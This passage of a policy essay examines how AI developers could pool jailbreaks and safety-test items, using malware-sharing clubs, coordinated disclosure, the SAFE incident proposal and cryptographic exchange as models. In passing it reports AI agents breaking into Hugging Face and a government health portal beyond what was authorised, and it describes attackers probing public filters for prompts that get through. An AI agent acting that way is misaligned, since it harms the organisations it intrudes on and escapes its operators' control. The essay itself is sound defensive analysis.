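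Palo Alto Networks, another of the accused companies, told SecurityWeek that the rule didn't affect it. The company took files from VirusTotal and judged them itself, and VirusTotal kept supplying files to every subscriber. A sharing group can pressure a company by withholding something only if the company needs it.

A scanner was a good choice of contribution because it checks every file that people upload to VirusTotal, so its owner can't withhold the interesting findings. The owner could still install a weaker scanner than it sells, and outsiders would struggle to notice because VirusTotal warned that some products' features may not work there. AI developers could similarly put their jailbreak filters into a shared service, but they would have to restrict who could query it so that attackers couldn't use it to find prompts that get through.

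VirusTotal also prohibits using its results to compare antivirus products or to discredit a competitor. Some of the newer companies had done this in their marketing. The rule makes contributing less risky, and an AI pool would need a similar one because its records show where each model fails.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) is a group of competing security companies that share data about attacks. It began in 2014 with a handshake agreement among Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*.

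The Cyber Threat Alliance required each member to share 1,000 unique malware samples a day. Palo Alto Networks' *CryptoWall 3, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Future of Information Sharing* explains that this was too little because criminals were producing an estimated 1 million new pieces of malware a day. Each member's quota equalled 0.1% of that total. In June 2015, the founders' chief executives concluded that an exchange of this size wasn't very significant.

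Their analysts then spent 90 days pooling what they knew about a single extortion campaign, CryptoWall 3. Each founding member knew something the others didn't. The analysts also learned that counting indicators, such as the web addresses attackers use, was a poor way to measure contributions. One rare indicator might identify the attackers, while a hundred common ones might fit too many campaigns to identify any.

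The later rules reflect this. Neil Jenkins, the CTA's chief analytic officer, describes them in CyberScoop's *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*. Members must regularly share a minimum amount to see everything the others share. An algorithm scores each submission, with more points for speed and for context, such as the technique the attacker used. The CTA also tags each submission with the member's name, so a company that submits poor data embarrasses itself.

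Jenkins reported that members shared more than 3.5 million indicators a month, but conceded that they didn't share everything. Michael Daniel, the CTA's chief executive, told SC Media that the group could expel a free-rider but had never had to. The alliance had 26 members at the time, and 36 by 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Threat Alliance Extends Membership to 6+ Leading Cybersecurity Companies* (2022).

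These accounts come from people who run or belong to the CTA. The lack of expulsions could mean that the threat works, or that the minimum is easy to meet. Still, a mandatory minimum hasn't prevented a group of competitors from growing and lasting for years.

Daniel's best example of the CTA's value involved information that members lost very little by sharing. When the WannaCry malware appeared in 2017, security companies assumed that it spread by email and that they had missed the messages. The CTA's 14 members compared notes, found that none of them had seen such an email, and realised that the malware spread some other way. Daniel thought this saved 24 to 72 hours. AI developers could likewise report which known jailbreaks fail on their models. This would show other developers where a defence already exists, without revealing a weakness.

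### How members can game a contribution score

A score that counts submissions invites members to send large numbers of poor ones. Park, Alasmary and colleagues, in *QoI*, compared volume with quality for dozens of antivirus vendors. They used about 12,000 malware samples from eleven families, collected between 2011 and 2013, and treated the name that each vendor's scanner gave a sample as that vendor's contribution. Their quality score is a weighted sum:

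quality = w₁C + w₂R + w₃U + w₄N

C measures how often the vendor named the malware correctly, and R measures how relevant its samples were to other members. U is lower when the vendor uses vague names such as "trojan", and N is the share of the vendor's samples that nobody else submitted. The weights depend on what the exchange needs.

Most vendors scored significantly worse on correctness than on volume. Some had high volume but low overall quality, which Park and colleagues likened to free-riding, while others contributed less but did so well. The data came from VirusTotal scans, which no vendor was using to try to earn access. The study therefore shows that volume is a bad measure of contribution, but it doesn't show that companies exploit this.

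Uniqueness is much harder to judge for jailbreaks than for malware. A computer can instantly detect that two malware files are identical, but a program that compares text will count every rewording of a jailbreak as unique. If one member submits 1,000 rewordings of an old attack and another submits five new methods, a count of unique texts would put the first member ahead by 1,000 to 5, even though that member submitted only one method.

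An average quality score has the opposite weakness, because a member that submits one excellent attack and hides fifty others gets a perfect average. A club therefore needs minimums for both quantity and quality, as in ThreatList, a malware exchange run by AMTSO. ThreatList contributors also review one another's submissions and can challenge those they consider unsuitable. Scoring jailbreaks by how much safer they make a model would be harder to game, but computing the scores takes many tests.

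The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program scores each submitted indicator individually, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*. The scores help recipients decide what to look at first, but they give senders no reason to submit better indicators unless access or reputation depends on the scores.

### What a club cannot do

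A contribution requirement shuts out small developers that have few attacks to offer. Suppose a seventh developer, with no attacks of its own, would gain 6 from seeing the other six developers' contributions. Apart from the risk of a leak, letting it in would do the six little harm, but they refuse to keep the threat of exclusion credible. Attackers can then use the seventh developer's model instead, and the public loses most of the benefit of the six models' improved defences. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange, so far closed to non-members, could have the same effect.

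A club could set a lower minimum for a small company or accept other contributions, such as engineering work or tests of members' attacks on the company's model. It could also give the company a trained filter without the attacks used to build it. But if the filter is good enough, larger companies may prefer it to membership, so the club would have to reserve it for small companies.

Members can also pass attacks on, and non-members can find many attacks on public websites. If a non-member can get a share s of the pool's benefit without joining, contributing pays only if

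(1 − s)(N − 1)G > L

With six developers, G = 1 and L = 3, s must be below 0.4. Real exchanges contain much material that is available elsewhere. AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) reports that just under 30% of new samples appear on the list, which is AMTSO's main exchange, before any other source. If the same were true of jailbreaks, s could be about 0.7, and joining would bring an additional benefit of only 1.5. The disclosure cost would also fall, since a member reveals nothing by contributing a public attack. A club would do best to give no credit for public attacks, because they don't give anyone a reason to join.

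The RTTL also shows that a stated minimum may not bind many members. Members are supposed to upload at least 200 samples a day for full access, though AMTSO describes this as a requirement in one place and as encouragement in another. The system receives about 18,500 new samples a week, roughly what 13 members would supply if each uploaded the minimum.

### How tests become contaminated

Limiting how much people see matters most for tests, because tests can become contaminated. A test is contaminated when it has influenced the model it is supposed to measure. This can happen through the training data, or when a developer uses the test's scores to guide development, even without reading any items. For example, a developer contaminates a test by trying 20 versions of a filter and releasing the one with the best score.

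Evaluators can look for contamination by giving a model public and hidden versions of the same test. In this invented example, each version has 1,000 harmful requests. The older model came out before the public version, so it can't have learned from that version.

| Model | Refuses public requests | Refuses hidden requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| Older model | 85% | 83% | 2 points |

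The older model's gap suggests that the hidden requests are slightly harder, which leaves three points that contamination might explain. Those three points could also be chance, because the standard error of this difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about two points with 1,000 requests per version. It would fall to about 0.6 with 10,000 requests per version. A small test can therefore miss contamination that raises a score by several points.

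New attacks can succeed more often than known ones for reasons other than contamination. The trained attacker broke GPT-OSS-20B far more often than fixed attacks did, but it had learned from its failures, so it would probably have done better even if the developer had never seen the fixed attacks.

### Hidden test sets and limited submissions

Developers can test their models on the public practice set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark as often as they like and learn what kinds of requests to expect, but only the private set determines the official result. Training on the practice prompts will still raise the official score if the two sets are similar. That increase is a real improvement only if the model learns to refuse harmful requests in general, rather than just the style of the test.

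Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which gives developers less help preparing than a practice set would, but also fewer clues to the test's style. The items aren't completely secret, because many of the attacks come from public competitions and entrants know the attacks they wrote.

Even a well-hidden test set needs a limit on submissions. If developers can take the test repeatedly, some versions of a model will look better than they are by chance. Suppose a developer has many versions of a model, each of which would block 90% of attacks in the long run. On a 400-item test, a single score will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points.

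| Versions submitted | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 91.7% |
| 20 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 93.8% |

The developer could advertise 93.8% without having improved anything. The calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent. Similar versions tend to fail on the same items, so the gain from luck would usually be smaller, but a developer that uses each score to decide what to change next could gain more. With 10,000 items, the best of 100 versions would exceed the true rate by only about 0.8 points, so evaluators can allow more submissions on a large test. They can also require the developer to say before the test which version it will release, or count its first score instead of its best.

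### New items and retired ones

Test items that many models have faced may leak or become outdated, so evaluators have to replace them. An evaluator that replaces a tenth of its items each month, oldest first, will replace the whole test in ten months. It then has to run some older models on the new items to tell whether a higher score means a safer model or an easier test.

Gray Swan's competitions give it a large supply of attacks. In its challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. Even if only one in a hundred successes were distinct and good enough to keep, the challenge would add about 1,600 new items.

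Successful attacks are scarcest for the models that are hardest to break. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time (about one in nine) on the easiest model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 0.3% of the time (fewer than one in 300) on the hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra. A test that distinguishes between the strongest models will therefore take the most attempts to renew.

An evaluator has good reason to keep its current test items out of a shared pool. Once developers can train on them, the evaluator can no longer rely on the test, and it loses the comparisons and any income that depended on it. Other members can't easily compensate the evaluator with attacks, because it has no model to defend. Retired items are a much better contribution, because they no longer affect scores but developers can still learn from the methods behind them.

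AMTSO does something similar on a very short schedule. Its member testing laboratories can apply for a unique daily quota of malware samples from the RTTL, and other users get access after 24 hours. A sample can therefore be used for testing one day and for defence the next. The delay can't hide a sample from the company that contributed it, or from companies that had already found it elsewhere. For jailbreaks, evaluators would probably need more than a day, but a long delay would leave users exposed to attacks that developers could have blocked.

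Secrecy also makes a test hard for outsiders to check. They can't tell whether its items are realistic, whether the automated judge marks answers correctly, or whether the items happen to favour one company's model. Gray Swan publishes its methodology and a log of changes, which helps but wouldn't reveal a badly written item. An evaluator could let an independent inspector read a random sample in confidence. If the inspector checked 100 items and found no faults, the share of faulty items in the whole test would probably be below 3%. Publishing retired items would let everyone else check the evaluator's past work.

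Public tests don't have this problem. For example, outsiders can examine the public evaluations in Artificial Analysis's safety index, although developers can too.

### Access for vetted users

A pool doesn't have to choose between full access and none. The RTTL gives different groups different rights:

| Group | Access |
|---|---|
| Testing laboratories that are members | Can apply for their own daily quota, 24 hours before wider access |
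| Members that meet the minimum | Full access, including samples from emergency response teams and independent researchers |
| Recognised security companies that aren't members | Limited, depending on what each contributor allows |
| Academics | Limited, in some circumstances, for relevant research |

An AI pool could also set different levels of access. Everyone might see how many attacks the pool holds and what kinds of harm they involve, approved developers might see the attacks on their own models, and only a few vetted testers might see attacks that help with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to give the wider safety field access to some resources that are too sensitive to publish, which would require access levels like these.

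Quotas within each group can limit the damage from a leak. Suppose a pool holds 3,000 attacks and has 20 users, each with a 2% chance of leaking everything it has. If every user can see the whole pool, the expected number of leaked attacks is about 1,000. If each sees a random tenth, the expected number is about 120.

Small random quotas protect the exact text of the attacks, which is what matters for a test, but they may not protect the methods. If a pool of 3,000 attacks consists of 50 examples each of 60 methods, a random tenth will include nearly all 60. To keep methods from leaking, the organisers would have to divide the pool by method, and each defender would then miss most of what it needs. Small random quotas therefore suit tests much better than attacks shared for building defences.

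Someone also has to decide who gets access. In the RTTL, contributors control who sees their samples, and the default is AMTSO members only. This makes contributing safer, but AI developers with the same control could refuse access to the competitors they most want to see fail. If each of six developers shared with only two of the others, each would receive samples from an average of two developers instead of five.

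Leaving the decision to the members as a group isn't much better, since they also compete with many of the applicants. VirusTotal's rule drew this complaint in 2016. SecurityWeek pointed out that AMTSO, whose standards new scanners had to meet, consisted almost entirely of antivirus vendors and testing organisations. A public agency or a non-profit that doesn't sell models would have less reason to keep newcomers out, though it might refuse too many applicants to avoid blame for a leak.

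Even careful vetting will turn away many honest people. Suppose 200 people apply and four of them are criminals. If the vetting catches 90% of the criminals and refuses 10% of the honest applicants, it will turn away about 20 honest people and three or four criminals, so more than four in five refusals will be mistakes.

That is a strong reason to allow appeals, but AMTSO's public description of the RTTL mentions only an application and a licensing agreement. An AI pool could give refused applicants a general reason, such as an unverified employer or inadequate security, without revealing every check it makes. Somebody who neither made the original decision nor competes with the applicant should hear the appeal within a fixed time. A researcher who can't prove her computer is secure might still get supervised access to a few records. This would let her do some of her work and give the pool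 evidence for a later decision.

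## Passing on a finding without publishing it

Clubs and payments give a developer more reason to share an attack. The developer also needs less incentive when sharing is less risky, either because few people see the attack or because recipients get something less dangerous than its text.

### How CERT/CC handles software flaws

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated embargoes on software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, the AI Frontiers article on reporting jailbreaks, treat it as the model for AI. Their account and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describe roughly these steps:

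1. The finder reports the flaw privately to CERT/CC, which has an online system called VINCE for this.
2. Experts review the report and decide whether it warrants further action.
3. CERT/CC contacts the affected companies, which prepare fixes during the embargo.
4. After the companies release their fixes, CERT/CC publishes an advisory. It can also give the flaw a number in the public CVE catalogue, so that everyone calls it by the same name.

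The finder at first gives the full details of the flaw only to CERT/CC and the companies that have to fix it. Those companies can do as much with the report as if it were public, and none of them can suppress it indefinitely. The method fails if a recipient leaks the flaw or a company doesn't fix it in time. In 2003, one security company stopped reporting flaws to CERT over an alleged leak.

When several companies' models share a flaw, no single embargo length suits them all. Suppose four developers need 5, 12, 20 and 70 days to fix a jailbreak. If the embargo ends after 30 days, criminals can use the published jailbreak on the slowest developer's model for 40 days. If it lasts 70 days, the slowest developer has less reason to hurry, and its customers spend that time unaware of a flaw that criminals may already be exploiting. The coordinator could instead announce after 30 days which model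 is still vulnerable, without describing the attack.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so they need this kind of coordination at least as much as software flaws do. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a summary of a paper by Shayne Longpre and others, recommends a standard report that includes how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. Other developers can then run the same prompts and compare results. They need to make enough attempts, because a jailbreak that works 6 times out of 10 on one model and 3 out of 10 on another may be equally effective on both. According to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, the proposal also includes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports to the affected companies and manage when findings are published.

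Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a similar idea for jailbreaks, a clearinghouse. If the researcher with the universal jailbreak for three companies' models took it there, the clearinghouse would check who she is and have her accept a limited non-disclosure agreement. It would then grade the jailbreak on a scale created with all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether the models' answers are really dangerous.

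Next, the clearinghouse would notify all three developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. It could also host a shared dataset for the developers to train their filters on. After the embargo, the researcher could publish her work under her own name and receive a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

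Notifying developers simultaneously prevents one from fixing its model first and then advertising that its rivals' models are still vulnerable. But notifying governments could make developers less willing to take part, because a report from Amazon led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic had a fix. The clearinghouse could tell governments immediately about jailbreaks above a set severity threshold and about lesser ones after the embargo.

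The published figures would also need careful reading, since a popular model may have more reported jailbreaks simply because more people attack it. Comparing the time to fix is fairer, provided that developers can't call a jailbreak fixed after blocking only the exact prompt in the report.

Somebody must also decide whether a report describes a flaw at all, since people disagree about what a model should refuse. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a formal adjudication process intended to balance the interests of vendors and the wider community.

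### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, already does a small part of a clearinghouse's work. The paper *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the number of questions ranged from 7 to 53. The paper found little evidence that developers shared the reports they received with competitors. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

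FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case. The tool produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it. By default, it keeps no copy. The reporter can download the report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the tool instead directs her to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

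When Zhu and colleagues released the demo on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC's VINCE is one destination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this doesn't oblige them to act on a report. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage.

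FLARE-AI saves a finder time and helps her reach more of the affected companies. It doesn't grade reports, pay for them or enforce an embargo. It also doesn't reduce what she reveals, so she still has to trust every recipient she selects.

### Theft and incomplete fixes

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their tool doesn't store reports. But a clearinghouse that hosts training data has to store them.

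Suppose six developers each hold 100 different attacks, and each collection has a 1% chance of being stolen per year. On average, thieves would take six attacks a year. A central store holding all 600 attacks, with the same 1% risk, would add another six. If the store sent every attack to every developer, the average would rise to 42, counting an attack again each time another copy is stolen. Most of the added risk would come from the developers' copies, unless the central store were a much more tempting target.

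The clearinghouse can reduce its own share of the risk by deleting attacks promptly. If it received 600 a year and kept each for 30 days, it would hold only about 50 at a time. But it would then have no large dataset for training filters.

Developers may also be unable to fix some flaws before an embargo ends. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this view for hosted models with a separate filter, though altered attacks sometimes still got through. Developers cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, however long the embargo.

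Agents create a further difficulty. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that an agent's failure often comes from its behaviour, which leaves "no signature to match and no fix to deploy".

A clearinghouse could define a fix by its results. For instance, it might require the developer to block 95% of 200 attack variants that the developer hadn't seen. If the developer hadn't done this by the end of the embargo, the clearinghouse could publish the severity and the kind of harm but keep the method secret.

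### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal for sharing information about what went wrong when an AI system failed and how to prevent similar failures. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, the alliance includes more than 120 organisations, and Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat were among the companies that helped NVIDIA draft the proposal.

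According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report cases in which an AI system broke into another organisation's systems, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report a break-in even if its agent mistook the target for a simulation.

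| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the fix |

Members would also preserve prompts and records of the agent's actions and permissions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish what other companies need to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists tests, detection rules and recommended settings as possible results. For agents that reach real systems by mistake, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples such as blocking network access by default and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear what it may do. A company can adopt such settings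 without learning whose agent failed.

SAFE would probably receive few reports of ordinary jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone misuses it doesn't clearly fit the reporting rules. Members would also take a considerable risk by reporting, because the draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but the draft doesn't yet bind companies, so they lose nothing by supporting it.

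The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance on 2 September 2026. At about that time, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Microsoft and Amazon were members, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not joined. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds of companies were waiting for approval. He also conceded that some members would ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

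OpenAI supports reporting rules similar to those for software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, but it hasn't committed to a deadline. One of its agents broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, which it admitted was too slow.

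### Substitutes for the attack itself

A contributor can also keep the attack and send something it has made from it.

| What the contributor sends | What defenders can do | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash of the prompt | Search their records for that exact prompt | Very little, except to someone who already has the prompt | Misses any rewording |
| A description of the kind of attack | Look for examples of their own | The general weakness | May be too vague for defenders or clear enough for attackers |
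| A trained classifier | Filter inputs immediately | Hints about the prompts used in training | Attackers with a copy can practise against it |
| A fix | Adopt it, if their systems are similar | That the weakness probably existed | May not suit another model |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to a long, unpredictable text. SHA-256, a common method, gives very different results for two almost identical sentences:

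| Text | First eight characters of the hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

The only difference is the full stop. A paraphrase such as "A fast brown fox leaps over a sleepy dog" also has a different hash, so a search for the original would miss it. Developers could remove punctuation and capital letters before hashing, but this wouldn't help with changed words. They can therefore use hashes to find word-for-word copies of a known jailbreak, but hashes are nearly useless for blocking the method behind it.

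An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Paraphrases have similar embeddings, so a defender can use embeddings to search for reworded versions of an attack. But an embedding contains much more information about the text than a hash does, and a skilled recipient may be able to reconstruct part of the prompt from it.

Descriptions are the easiest substitute to produce. A developer might tell others that its safeguards weaken in very long conversations. A company with a good testing team could then investigate, but a small one might not find the problem. If the description leaked, criminals could investigate too, so this method gives up the same secrecy while saving defenders less work than it might seem to.

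A trained classifier, such as a jailbreak filter, is more useful because the recipient can install it without seeing any attacks. Some companies already publish filters, including Mistral, which released Shieldstral in August 2026 with weights that anyone can download. Attackers can also download such a filter and try prompts on it until one gets through, without a developer noticing the failed attempts and closing their accounts.

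A classifier can also reveal something about its training data, because it is often more confident about examples it has trained on than about new ones. Suppose it gives a score above 0.95 to 60% of the jailbreaks in its training data and 20% of similar jailbreaks that weren't in it. Someone tests a jailbreak that had a 50% chance of being in the training data, and gets a score above 0.95. The chance that it was in the data is now

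0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

The tester already had the jailbreak, so the result doesn't provide a new attack. But it may show a rival that the contributor knew of a particular weakness. A tester can also search for inputs that score especially high, which may expose typical wording from the training data.

The contributor can limit these leaks by training on many imitations of each attack, or by adding random noise during training so that no single example has much influence, though noise usually makes the classifier less accurate. The contributor could also keep the classifier on its own server and limit the number of queries, but it would then see the other developers' user inputs.

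Fixes reveal the least when they are general rules, such as the network restrictions in the SAFE proposal. Fixes that change the model itself are harder to transfer. A developer that has retrained its model can't send the result to a rival without giving away the model, and the same training might make the rival's model refuse harmless requests.

### The Phish-Market protocol

Moran and Moore designed a way for competitors to sell attack data without learning much about one another. They meant it for the take-down companies that refused to exchange their lists of phishing websites. A company with a long list feared free-riding, while one with gaps didn't want competitors to find out about them or learn which banks it worked for.

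With a trusted intermediary, the exchange would be easy. The intermediary would compare both lists, give the buyer only the new websites that imitated its clients, and tell the seller how many to charge for. Moran and Moore, in *The Phish Market Protocol*, replaced the intermediary with cryptography. For each website, the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The buyer commits to the list of addresses it already has. It sends the seller a short code that fixes the list without revealing it.
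2. The seller sends a tag with the name of the imitated bank, and a similar commitment to the website's address.
3. The buyer takes either the address or a secret key. It can't take both, and the seller can't tell which it took.
4. The buyer returns a sealed payment of 1 or 0, with one proof that it paid and another that it already had the address. It starts with a key that lets it fake one of these proofs. The key from step 3 lets it fake the other.
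5. At the end of an agreed period, the seller combines the sealed payments and the buyer opens only the total.

A buyer that takes a new address must use its only key to fake the proof that it already had the address, so its proof of payment must be real. A buyer that already had the address can prove this honestly and fake the proof of payment. A buyer that isn't interested in the bank takes the second key, fakes both proofs and pays nothing. The seller sees the same kind of message in every case.

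For example, suppose the buyer works for Banks A and B:

| Website imitates | Buyer already has it? | Buyer takes | Sealed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | No | Address | 1 |
| Bank B | Yes | Address | 0 |
| Bank C | No | Key | 0 |
| Bank A | No | Address | 1 |

The seller learns that it sold two addresses, but not which two.

Moran and Moore tested the protocol on two real companies' lists from the first two weeks of April 2009, one with 8,582 addresses and the other with 17,721. On a single ordinary server, each address took an average of 5.13 seconds to exchange, including time spent waiting for others, and none took more than 37 seconds. This delay is negligible for websites that could otherwise stay online for days. The test showed that the protocol was fast enough, but Moran and Moore wrote that they still had to persuade the companies that sharing was a good idea.

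The protocol can't stop a seller from offering worthless or wrongly tagged items. The buyer can only pay less in future or stop buying. A seller could also tag every item in a period with the same bank's name, then check the total to learn whether that bank was a client. Moran and Moore suggested showing the buyer all the tags so it could notice this.

### What would have to change for jailbreaks

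Such payments could make sharing worthwhile for AI developers even if they exchange attacks only once. In the example with six developers, a contributor loses 3 and each of the others gains 1 from its attacks. If each recipient pays a price P, the contributor's net gain from sharing is 5P − 3, whatever the others do. Any price between 0.6 and 1 leaves both the contributor and the recipients better off.

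Even the developer with the strongest model, which gains only 0.4 from each of the others, now has a reason to contribute, because it can sell its attacks without buying any. The remaining developers would then have only four customers each, so the price would have to be above 0.75.

But buyers can judge a phishing address much more easily than a jailbreak. The protocol compares exact hashes to recognise addresses that the buyer already has, so a seller could reword one jailbreak a thousand times and charge for each version. Developers would need a way to compare the methods behind jailbreaks instead of their wording. They would also have to agree on what counts as useful, because a jailbreak may work only some of the time, fail on the buyer's model, or already be covered by the buyer's filter.

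Jailbreaks also vary more in value than phishing addresses do. Each sealed payment could be a whole number from 0 to 4 that reflects the jailbreak's severity, and the seller could still add up the payments without opening them. The buyer would have to prove that each payment was in this range and matched the agreed severity. Proving the match would be difficult if nobody else could see the jailbreak.

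Secrecy would also be harder to keep with fewer items on offer. A seller that learns 600 of its 8,000 phishing addresses were sold can infer little about any one of them. But if a developer offers three jailbreaks in a month and sells all three, it learns that each was new to its rival and may still work on the rival's model. Settling accounts once a year, or combining several sellers' totals, would hide more. The protocol also protects a jailbreak only until the sale, after which the buyer can leak the text like any other recipient.

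### Tests that the developer never sees

Evaluators want to measure a developer's model without giving the developer their test items. They can do this by running the test on their own computers if they have a copy of the model. Some models can be downloaded by anyone, but the makers of the leading closed models are unlikely to hand over copies because they could be stolen.

One possible compromise is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. The hardware first provides a signed statement of which program is running, so the evaluator and the developer can both check that it will release only the agreed results. The evaluator then puts in the encrypted test, and the developer puts in the encrypted model. The developer might learn that its model resisted 94% of attacks involving fraud and 81% involving cyber-attacks,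 without seeing any of the prompts.

The developer can use these scores to decide where to search for weaknesses and to check whether a new filter works. It can't train directly on attacks it doesn't have, which keeps the test valid but makes it harder to build a defence. The evaluator would still have to limit submissions, as with any hidden test.

Enclaves could also solve part of the payment problem. Suppose a researcher says she has a universal jailbreak, but she doesn't want to reveal it before the developer pays, and the developer doesn't want to pay before knowing that it works. She puts the jailbreak into the enclave, and the developer puts in its current model and 50 harmful requests of its choice. If the program reports that the jailbreak worked on 45 of them, the developer knows it is worth buying before seeing the text. The enclave would also have to run an automated judge whose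 verdicts both sides trust.

The enclave's protection depends on hardware that may have flaws. Running a very large model in an enclave also requires many protected chips working together, and somebody has to check that the program doesn't leak prompts through its results or error messages. To fix the weakness, the developer eventually needs either the attack or a filter trained on it inside the enclave. Such a filter could leak information about the attack in the same ways as any other classifier.
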